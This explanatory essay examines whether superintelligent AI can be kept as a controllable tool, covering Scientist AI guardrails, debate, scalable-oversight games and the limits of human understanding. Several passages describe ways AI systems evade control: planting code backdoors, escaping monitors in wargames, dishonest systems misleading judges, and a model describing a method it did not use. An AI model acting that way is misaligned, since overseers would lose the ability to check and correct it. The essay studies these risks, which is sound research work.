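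The example shows that a system can do harm without carrying out any plan, if it selects answers by what happens after someone reads them. Google Maps does not have this problem, because it scores routes by things like distance and traffic, not by how the display affects the driver. Karnofsky's proposal works best where people can specify in advance how to score answers and can check the result. It is weaker for the plans that would make a superintelligence worth having, because people would struggle to check them.

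### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes four types of advanced AI. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue long-range goals in the world. A tool is ordinary software made much more capable, with no goals of its own. In an epidemic, an oracle would describe a vaccine and a genie would make one when told to. A sovereign charged with protecting public health might act before anyone knew there was an epidemic.

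Bostrom thought an oracle would be the easiest of these to confine, though it would give enormous power to whoever asked the questions. He doubted that a very powerful tool would stay harmless, because a strong search finds solutions its designers never thought of. He described an experiment in which researchers used a program to evolve a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. The winning circuit was a crude radio that picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The program had no goals of its own, but it met its specification by using a part of the world that the researchers had assumed was irrelevant.

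### Why tools might lose to agents

Even a perfectly safe tool would have to compete with agents for users. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools and would beat them in the market. He reasoned that people are slow and expensive, so a trading program that waits for approval loses to one that doesn't. Once a system is better than its supervisor, the supervisor's corrections also start to make the results worse, as happened in chess.

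A system administrator had described the same shift from tool to agent in the comments on Karnofsky's essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software already acts without human input. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's involvement.

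Gwern also argued that a system wastes effort on material it has already mastered if it studies only what people give it. A system that chooses its next example, decides how long to work on a problem or adjusts its own design will learn faster. Gwern counted all of these as actions, which a system can learn to do well through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). On this view, the methods that make a tool more intelligent also make it an agent.

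The evidence since then is mixed. Language models learned law, chemistry and programming from a fixed mass of text that they had no part in choosing, which counts against the strong form of the argument. But the recent gains on long tasks came with the addition of reinforcement learning and loops in which the models use software tools. Gwern's argument also fails to distinguish choices about a program's own computation from choices that serve goals in the outside world. A program that picks its next training example need not have any goals outside the computer, and those are the goals that would bring it into conflict with people.

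### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of superintelligence as many AI services rather than as the single rational agent that studies usually imagine. He observed that the idea of such an agent began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Each AI service would do a bounded job with limited time and resources, then deliver the result, and would need no goal that outlasted the job. To design a bridge, one service might propose plans, another simulate them and a third look for flaws, with an engineer making the choice. Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself.

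Drexler's proposal shows how an economy could get superintelligent work done without a superintelligent agent, but it would not stop anyone from making one by wiring bounded services into a loop and giving the loop a long-term goal. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum post, adds that people who know how to build safe systems could probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents. It also quotes Drexler as saying that he did not mean "to disregard agent-focused concerns". The teams of agents that companies run today divide labour much as he described, but many copies of one general model often do all the jobs, so a flaw in the model appears everywhere at once.

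### Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal). They argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way people fear, so removing one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals and be able to do almost nothing except report probabilities.

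It has two parts. The first, the world model, produces theories about what causes what, written as statements in ordinary or formal language. It uses Bayes' rule to weight each theory in proportion to how probable the theory makes the observed data, multiplied by a score for simplicity. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves that score.

The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. Ideally, it averages the predictions of every theory according to their weights. Suppose two theories of a chemical process are equally short and fit the data equally well, but one gives a 30% chance of an explosion and the other gives none. The machine would return 15%. If the no-explosion theory took two more bits to write, it would count for a quarter as much as the other, and the result would rise to 24%. An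 ordinary neural network might settle on the no-explosion theory alone and report no danger.

Nobody can average over every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues would train it largely on examples that the world model generates. They compare this to Go, which has rules that fit on a page but is extremely hard to play well. AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated from the rules. They argue that a good set of theories could likewise supply unlimited practice questions, and that more computing power would bring the network's answers closer to the correct probabilities.

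A system trained on human writing might just learn to repeat what people say. To prevent this, the design treats "someone wrote X" as an observation and "X is true" as one possible cause of it, alongside others such as a mistake or a wish to deceive. The system has to estimate how probable each cause is.

Several further measures are meant to keep the system from having goals. Training uses a fixed set of data, so changing the world can never improve the system's score. Every well-formed question has one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. The system keeps no memory between questions. A theory with a hidden agenda would need extra bits to describe it, and ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable.

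Publishing a prediction can change the outcome. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to empty their accounts, while a reassuring forecast may keep the bank open, so either could come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This excludes the forecast's own influence from the answer, but the answer may be wrong once it is published.

### A veto over agents

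Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents even if advised not to, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. For example, an agent that manages a company's servers might propose deleting old backups to free space. The guardrail would estimate the probability that the deletion would violate at least one plausible reading of the company's safety rules, and block it if that probability was above a set limit. It would not need goals to do this, since the company sets the limit and ordinary software applies it.

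Proponents of guardrails accept that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could find a way around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a filter weaker than the system behind it cannot reliably block every harmful request. But if the filter is just as capable as the agent and costs about as much to run, there may be little reason to use the untrusted agent at all.

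One possible reply is that checking a plan can be much easier than thinking of it. *AI and World Models* (2026) relies on this for a related design called Engineer AI, in which neural networks propose proofs that a system is safe and conventional software verifies them. This works for proofs because a short program can check every line. But whether a plan to delete backups will hurt anyone depends on facts about the world, and judging that may take as much knowledge as making the plan did.

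### From proposal to safety case

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its main published result is a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). The paper examines the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that assigns probabilities. Separate software, the Scaffold, decides whether to release each answer, partly by comparing the probability of harm if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it.

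The central requirement of the 2026 design is that nobody may select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. If engineers published election forecasts from several versions and kept the most accurate version, they might favour one whose forecasts came true because they swayed voters. Under the design, engineers may use what happened after a forecast only as data for a later round of training.

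The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount even with the guardrail in place. If all possible Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, this probability is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group.

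The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues illustrate R with a chatbot that could cause severe psychological harm to 100 users, but only if the guardrail wrongly passed 100 critical messages to each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. The researchers stress that the theorem does not assume independence, but this estimate does, and it is far too low if the mistakes are correlated. A network that had not learned that flattery can be harmful might make every one of those mistakes for the same reason.

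Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest errors or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. Yet LawZero promotes the system as "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI, a claim that goes well beyond what the paper establishes.

Other researchers have started to work out the details of the design. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a fixed rule for choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts, so that neither the system nor its operator has any discretion. It also suggests that a guardrail could compare the top of a range of probabilities with the limit, then release an answer, withhold it or refer it to a person.

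The July paper contains no experiments. It specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished method for it. By 2025, researchers had tried the proposed way of generating theories only in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. LawZero (2026) announced in late July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the system at scale. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. The leading alternative to agents will therefore probably first reach the market as a safety device for agents.

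### A user who carries out every plan

Suppose the owner of a chain of shops asks a system every morning how to raise profits. She does whatever it recommends without asking why, and reports the results the next day.

Karnofsky's tool is a system that calculates the best action but has no instruction to execute it. A business owner who does whatever the system recommends puts that step back. Under the causal test of agency, an agent is whatever adapts when the effects of actions change, and the owner hardly qualifies. If a price cut stopped attracting customers, the system would recommend something else, while she would keep following its recommendations. She set the goal and can still stop asking for recommendations, but the system does the planning, so the agent is the two of them together.

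Scientist AI only gives the probability that a plan will succeed, which leaves more of the work to the user. But a user who wants to raise profits could write a short program that generates a million plans and picks the one Scientist AI rates most likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues warn that users could turn the system into an agent in much this way. Searching also makes errors more dangerous. If the system badly overrates a few plans, the program is likely to pick one of them. A guardrail that underrates some harms has the same weakness.

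Drexler's services would give her separate advice on prices, staff and advertising. Each piece might be sensible, but nobody would check whether the staffing plan could deliver what the advertisements promised. Gwern would point out that she only adds delay, and that a competitor will connect the system directly to the tills.

Another forum post, *Tools versus agents*, describes a hypothetical tool that someone has asked to prevent human suffering. The tool suggests either killing everyone or curing all diseases. Almost any user would reject the first plan, and Karnofsky's proposal relies on such rejections for its safety. This safeguard is lost when the user stops reading the plans, and it does little when a plan is too complicated for her to see what is wrong with it.

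### Necessity or choice

Companies have mostly chosen to sell agents. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Meta's competing agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half.

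Microsoft has tried to limit AI agents while still building them. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes a team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that aims to build superintelligence that stays subordinate to people. In September 2026 the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

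These rules are for obedient agents, since a tool in Karnofsky's sense would have no reason to resist shutdown. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in agents. Technology Record's *Issue 40* (2026) describes Microsoft's Agent 365, which lets companies register their agents, limit what the agents can access and monitor what they do. The code will work only if training can make a model put control first, which is the alignment problem that tool AI was supposed to avoid.

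The incentive to build agents is partly technical. A program that defends a network against an automated attack is useless if it waits for a person to approve each move. Much of the remaining incentive depends on how many checks a company thinks its customers will tolerate. If an agent takes 300 steps to repair a website, the site's owner would need two and a half hours to approve them all at half a minute each, but may need only five minutes if she approves just the deletions and payments.

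Research is the most important case, because companies hope that agents will speed it up. Bengio and colleagues argue that science doesn't need agents. Their system would suggest the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty the most, and people would decide which to run. No one has built such a system at the scale of the leading models, so nobody knows how much slower than agents it would be. Even a small disadvantage could matter to a company whose rivals use agents, which is one reason some campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence but still allow AI tools.

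## Ideas and decisions that humans cannot follow

Plans for keeping AI a tool assume that people can judge a system's recommendations before acting on them. The second step of Harari's argument is that they increasingly can't. CleanTechnica's *How “Move 37” Revealed The Perils Of AI* reports that in a 2024 article for *The Guardian* he suggested "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence", because it explores ideas that human minds pass over and even its makers can't say how it reaches them. In July 2026 he gave Jiménez Barca the example of an AI weapon that invents another weapon nobody has thought of. But a new weapon may be easy to understand once it exists, so novelty alone doesn't put an idea beyond human understanding.

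"Following" an AI system can mean predicting what it will do, explaining why it did it, checking whether the result is right, or being able to understand it fully given enough time and teaching. In everyday life, people can often do some of these without being able to do the others. A passenger who can't predict which streets a taxi driver will take can still see whether the taxi has reached the station. Bakers could check that a loaf had risen for thousands of years before anyone could explain what yeast does. A student who can't explain a theorem today may understand it fully in a year.

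The ability to check results matters most for control, because someone who can reliably tell good results from bad ones can reject the bad ones without knowing where they came from. The most extreme claim, that no human will ever be able to understand some ideas, has the least evidence.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Vernor Vinge noticed that novelists cannot write convincingly about a mind much more intelligent than their own, because they would have to work out what it would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point with chess. If a beginner could predict every move of a strong chess engine, she could play as well as the engine by making those moves herself. She cannot predict the moves, but she can predict with great confidence that the engine will beat her, because she knows its goal and how well it plays.

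People could trust a superintelligent doctor if it really aimed to cure them, even if they couldn't predict what it would prescribe. If it had a different goal, they should expect it to achieve that goal instead.

Unpredictable behaviour can still have firm limits. People can't predict the chess engine's next move, but they know it will be legal because a few lines of ordinary code reject illegal moves. Harari was therefore too quick to conclude that built-in safety mechanisms can't contain a system whose behaviour people can't anticipate, although most dangers are harder to define than an illegal chess move.

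Forecasts that a system will succeed also depend on its past record. In 2023 KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional, lost 14 games out of 15 to an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine. He exploited a weakness that another program had found and that hardly ever comes up in ordinary play. People could reliably predict that KataGo would win only in the kinds of game they had already seen.

### Move 37

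Harari's main example of an unfathomable decision is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo and the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, in March 2016. AlphaGo put a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Teachers had long advised against this, because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the side. The professional commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about one time in 10,000. The move proved pivotal, and AlphaGo won. Mustafa Suleyman, who helped create the program, wrote later that the team could not explain how it had chosen the move.

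Go players did better, and soon explained the move in their own terms. It gave up territory at the side for influence over the centre, where the stone worked with others already on the board. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that after superhuman programs appeared, professionals made markedly better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before.

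Players can now explain why move 37 was good, but nobody can explain how the calculations in AlphaGo's network led it to favour the move. The players' explanation is enough for Go because everyone knows the program's only goal was to win, but that kind of explanation would not be enough for a system that might have been pursuing another goal.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The players learned from AlphaGo by studying its games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from a network and teach them to people. They used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

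When AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, it produces long lists of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers, and searched for directions that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it rejected. They kept only concepts that passed two tests. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that a network without it could learn it from examples and use it to choose moves. It also had to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games captured it better than patterns from human games did. The novelty test removed 27% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test.

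Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, each looked for the best move in a set of puzzles. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's answers, with the lines it had calculated, and gave them new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
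| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so these percentages come to 13 right out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The fourth grandmaster solved just one more puzzle after the lesson than before. One concept involved advancing a pawn beside AlphaZero's own king, which gained space but left the king exposed. The grandmaster who studied it called the plan "not natural", and found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of the four after it.

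This is encouraging but weak evidence. All four players saw AlphaZero's answers, so no comparison group could show how much of the gain came from practice or easier puzzles. More importantly, the researchers had discarded every concept that another network could not learn. The study therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is new to humans and learnable by them, but not how much of the rest humans could learn.

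### Proofs that arrived before their explanation

Some recent cases in mathematics are much harder. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof, written by its Claude model, of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI published another a few hours later.

The conjecture concerns two ways of getting one number from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Bigger grids have more products, about 2.4 billion billion for a 20-by-20 grid. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut made of additions and multiplications, a conjecture mathematicians write as VP ≠ VNP.

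In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic proved an n-by-n grid requires at least 2 to the power of c(log n)^(4/3) operations, where c is a constant. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, such as n³, because a fixed power of n equals 2 to the power of a constant times log n. For more than forty years, the best proven lower bound was about n² log n, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

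Claude is the only named author of the 70-page paper. It came with 73,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. The day after the release, Scott Aaronson, a leading complexity theorist, described the proof techniques in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) from "what little I understand so far". According to Aaronson, the Lean versions certified both proofs to a standard well beyond what journals normally ask for, so experts knew that the theorem was true before they understood why.

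Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement it is given, but not whether that statement is the one mathematicians intended. 新智元 notes that an assumption could be missing or a definition altered. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof.

Humans may soon come to understand ideas that they cannot follow at first. In October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture holds that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations in a system, finding values that satisfy just 1% is intractable. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) describes the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the first night, she called the central construction "some alien craziness" and said the paper was impossible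 to read without AI help. About three weeks later, after studying it with colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, she was giving lectures on it and had a short name for the main new idea. When OpenAI disproved another long-standing conjecture at the end of October, two researchers posted simpler versions of the argument within days, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

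Mathematicians have always been able to check a proof without fully understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he writes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), "I had nothing." He understood the result only years later, when he helped write a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous theorems and trusts the people who have read the proofs.

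With AI, it is possible that nobody has read a paper, including its listed authors. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of this. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. Such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. All authors must now be human and may submit at most five papers each. Every paper needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits, which suggests that STOC values clear explanation as well as true theorems.

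### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose a host wants to find five people at a party of 30 who are all friends with one another. There are 142,506 possible groups of five, but if a guest suggests one, the host can check it by asking about only ten pairs. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow uses a larger version, finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group, and there are far too many to try. Checking a proposed group of 300 means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly.

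The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It remains open, but most researchers think the answer is no, and Aaronson puts his own confidence at 96%. If they are right, a weaker party will always be able to check some answers that it could never have found.

Formal proofs are answers of this kind, and AI has improved quickly at producing them. In 2022 Fortnow thought it would be a long time before a system could fill in the details of his proofs and verify them. Less than five years later, he writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), AI models were finding the proofs themselves.

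The advantage disappears if the claim is reversed. If a guest says that no five people at the party are mutual friends, the host can't confirm it by asking about ten pairs, and may have to check every group of five. Many safety questions take this form. It is easy to check that a program contains a hidden fault if someone points to the fault, but it usually isn't easy to check that the program contains none.

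### Debate before a weaker judge

One way around this is to have a second AI system look for the fault. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two systems argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge, perhaps a person, picks the winner. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge only has to follow the dispute.

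For example, one system reports that 1,024 receipts add up to £52,310, and the judge has time to read just one receipt. A second system disputes the total. The first must then state a subtotal for each half of the pile, and the judge confirms that the two subtotals add up to £52,310. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the second system picks it out. They repeat the process on that half, and after ten rounds one receipt remains. The judge reads it and can catch the false total by comparing the receipt with the amount the first system claimed for it.

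In an early test, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% in a simple baseline without debate.

The receipts are an easy case because the second system can add up any part of the pile itself. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano found a serious problem with cases where the second system can't check the argument this way. Suppose a dishonest system gives an argument of 1,000 steps, each of which looks sound. Its opponent has other reasons to think the conclusion is false, but can't find the bad step. It can only tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere. The judge can't accept that as a refutation, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a long, correct argument.

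Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since worked on rules that make this tactic fail. In a scheme they published in 2025, one system breaks its claim into parts and the other estimates how probable each part is, without having to locate the error. They proved that these rules reward honesty, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small differences in those probabilities. Nobody knows how many real arguments meet that condition. Debate also depends on the two systems being opponents, and two capable systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

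### What happens as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how much stronger than its overseer a system can be before oversight fails. It sets language models against one another in four games, in which a Guard tries to catch misbehaviour and a Houdini tries to get away with it. In Debate, the judge is the Guard. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a fault that the Houdini may have planted. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping while a third model narrates.

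The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They gave each model a rating for each role in each game, and measured its general ability by its rating on a public website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They fitted lines to these ratings and used them to estimate the Guard's chance of success against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability.

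| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate did hardly better than guessing, even though its success rate was by far the highest, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A random player almost never wins the other games, so a 10% success rate there reflects some skill. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

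These figures assume the most favourable number of steps. A trusted model can oversee one slightly stronger than itself, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 73%. Engels and colleagues also considered the case where people must repeat the whole process for each new generation of AI and any failure is permanent. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance that people are still in control drops below half after seven generations.

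The trends differed between games, which could help designers. In Debate, models with higher general ability were better judges but no better at winning as debaters, so progress favoured the overseer. In Backdoor Code, progress favoured the attacker because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, though they were no better at hiding a working one.

The numbers should not be taken as forecasts. The researchers used models available in early 2025, such as GPT-4o, and told them to misbehave. Catching a model that is following such instructions is different from catching one that has its own reasons to misbehave. The planted faults were also often obvious to people. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that a clever procedure will automatically let a weaker overseer keep up with the system it oversees.

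### Explanations that leave something out

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that when people can't check an advanced system's result, examining the reasoning behind it will also fail. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully explainable, because people can verify its code. In earlier work he argued that for some decisions of an advanced system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to a person. The only completely accurate account of a network's decision is the entire calculation, which is far too long for anyone to take in, and any summary short enough to read leaves something out.

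That is true, but it is also true when an engineer explains why a bridge stands up. The engineer doesn't mention every rivet, and the explanation is still good if the missing details wouldn't change the conclusion. People don't need complete accuracy for most purposes. Yampolskiy's point is stronger when a system might be working against its users, because a summary could then leave out the part that matters. His paper, part of a wider argument that full control is impossible, concentrates on that kind of worst case.

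Researchers in a field called interpretability try to find out which parts of the calculation matter. Schut and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and also tested the concepts they found. When they strengthened a concept's direction inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles involving that concept, which suggests that the concept affects its play.

Similar methods work to some extent on language models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, but it hadn't used that method. They reported that their methods gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

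Farrell and Shalizi suggest in their Knight Institute essay that some of the patterns inside a network may correspond to no human concept, and that researchers may be able to label others without knowing exactly what they do. Interpretability research could also find strong evidence of a problem, such as a pattern that produces deceptive answers, but it could not rule one out unless researchers could account for nearly everything the network does.

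### Decisions with no quick check

A game of Go has a winner, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, but many of the decisions that Harari worries about have no comparable test.

Some decisions take effect too slowly for people to judge them by their results. If an AI system redesigned a country's pensions, nobody would know for thirty years whether the new rules had worked, and by then changes in wages, migration and medicine would make the effect of the rules hard to isolate. Other decisions leave part of the evidence missing. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. It could find out by lending to a few of them at random, if it were willing to pay for the test.

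Other decisions happen only once. If the government in Harari's imagined crash obeys the AI system's unexplained instruction and the markets recover, it can't rerun the crash to see whether they would have recovered anyway. The system's past record would help, but there have been few crashes to build one from, and KataGo's defeats show that a nearly perfect record can hide a weakness. A recommendation to strike first in a war would be worse, because waiting for evidence might be the mistake.

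People and a superintelligent system could also disagree about values. Suppose the system recommends closing a rural hospital because the money would save more lives in a city. People can check parts of the forecast, such as the number of patients, but no test will show whether it is fair to make the villagers travel further. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help with that question, so people have no reason to defer to a machine on it. The danger is that a single recommendation combines the forecast with a judgement about fairness, and the minister who signs it can't tell the two apart.

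Harari considers this a threat to democracy. He argued in the *Guardian* article that if black boxes make more and more of the decisions about people's lives, voters can't understand or challenge those decisions, and electing a president becomes an empty ceremony. Farrell and Shalizi's Knight Institute essay compares AI with markets and bureaucracies. The comparison partly answers Harari's concern, since no citizen has ever followed everything a tax office does.

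A citizen who gets a tax bill can ask for the reason, find that the office has her income wrong, and appeal, all without understanding how the whole office works. If an AI model calculated the bill, she wouldn't need to understand its whole network either, but the reason it gave her would have to be the real one. A model that says it added two numbers by carrying the one, when it used a different method, could also give her a sensible reason that had nothing to do with how it calculated her bill.

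## What control means and whether it can be proved impossible

A taxpayer who successfully appeals a wrong bill has some control over a tax office she doesn't understand. In his third step, Harari denies that people could have similar control over advanced AI. Some researchers go further and argue that mathematics or logic rules out any control of a superintelligence. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "control".

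### Setting and achieving goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long discussions of losing control rarely include a definition of control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A lottery winner didn't control the draw, because she couldn't win reliably. Achieving the goal must also depend on what someone does, so nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway.

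On this account, being in control requires four things:

- **Setting and resetting goals.** People must be able to choose goals, and to change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
- **A working loop.** Something must sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene and then sense again. A thermostat does this when it reads the temperature, compares it with the target, switches the heater on and takes another reading.
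- **Requisite variety.** There must be enough different responses to deal with whatever might get in the way.
- **Aligned parts.** The parts of the system must work toward the same end. A delivery company's drivers have goals of their own, so the company uses routes, rules and bonuses to make those goals fit with delivering parcels on time.

Chin and colleagues are interested more in whether people get what they want than in whether people can give orders to a machine. By this measure, people could lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence swamped the courts, judges could no longer reach reliable verdicts, even though no machine would be deciding cases.

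A definition this wide also covers minor mishaps. Chin and colleagues include an Air Canada chatbot that offered a customer a discount against company policy. The fear about superintelligence is specifically that people couldn't stop or redirect the system itself. Lacking that ability would be a much worse problem than an unplanned discount, even with a chatbot.

### Requisite variety

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated the law of requisite variety in 1956. Suppose the temperature outside a house is always −5, 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees, and the owner wants the room between 18 and 22. Her heater has three settings: off, 10 degrees warmer than outside, and 20 degrees warmer. When it is 0, 10 or 20 degrees outside, one setting brings the room to exactly 20. When it is −5, 5 or 15 outside, she can get no closer than 5 degrees from 20.

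With six outside temperatures and three settings, she will get at least two different room temperatures whatever she chooses. In general, the number of different results can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To keep the room at 20 degrees for all six outside temperatures, she needs six settings.

The settings help only if she uses them. If she buys a heater with all six but locks out the highest to save money, the room will be at 15 degrees when it is −5 outside. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts. Speed matters too, since a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless however powerful the heater was.

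A superintelligence could do far more things than people could prepare for, but the law doesn't prove that they couldn't control it. The law assumes that no single response gives the same result against two different disturbances, which is true of the heater but not of every safeguard. Cutting the power stops an AI system from doing any of a million harmful things, so its operator doesn't need a different response to each. She does need to notice the problem in time, and the system must not be able to stop her from cutting the power.

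### Four ways to obey an order

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under the third type, which Yampolskiy calls "aligned" and Uuk and colleagues call "intention-based", it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it acts without waiting for an order, and might stop at a gym because it has worked out that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

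Yampolskiy argues that none of these gives people both control and safety. A car that takes orders literally can kill its passenger, and a car that decides everything leaves the passenger with no say. He adds that people sometimes give malicious orders, so keeping humans in charge is dangerous too.

This treats literal obedience as the most complete form of control, which is doubtful. The passenger presumably wants to get out of the car alive, so if control means achieving one's goals, she has more of it in the car that pulls over safely than in the one that stops in traffic. The types can also be combined. A car could normally interpret its passenger's wishes but have a button that stops it immediately. A passenger who let the car plan her whole day could still press the button, and would lose control when she could no longer reverse that decision.

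### Definitions of losing control

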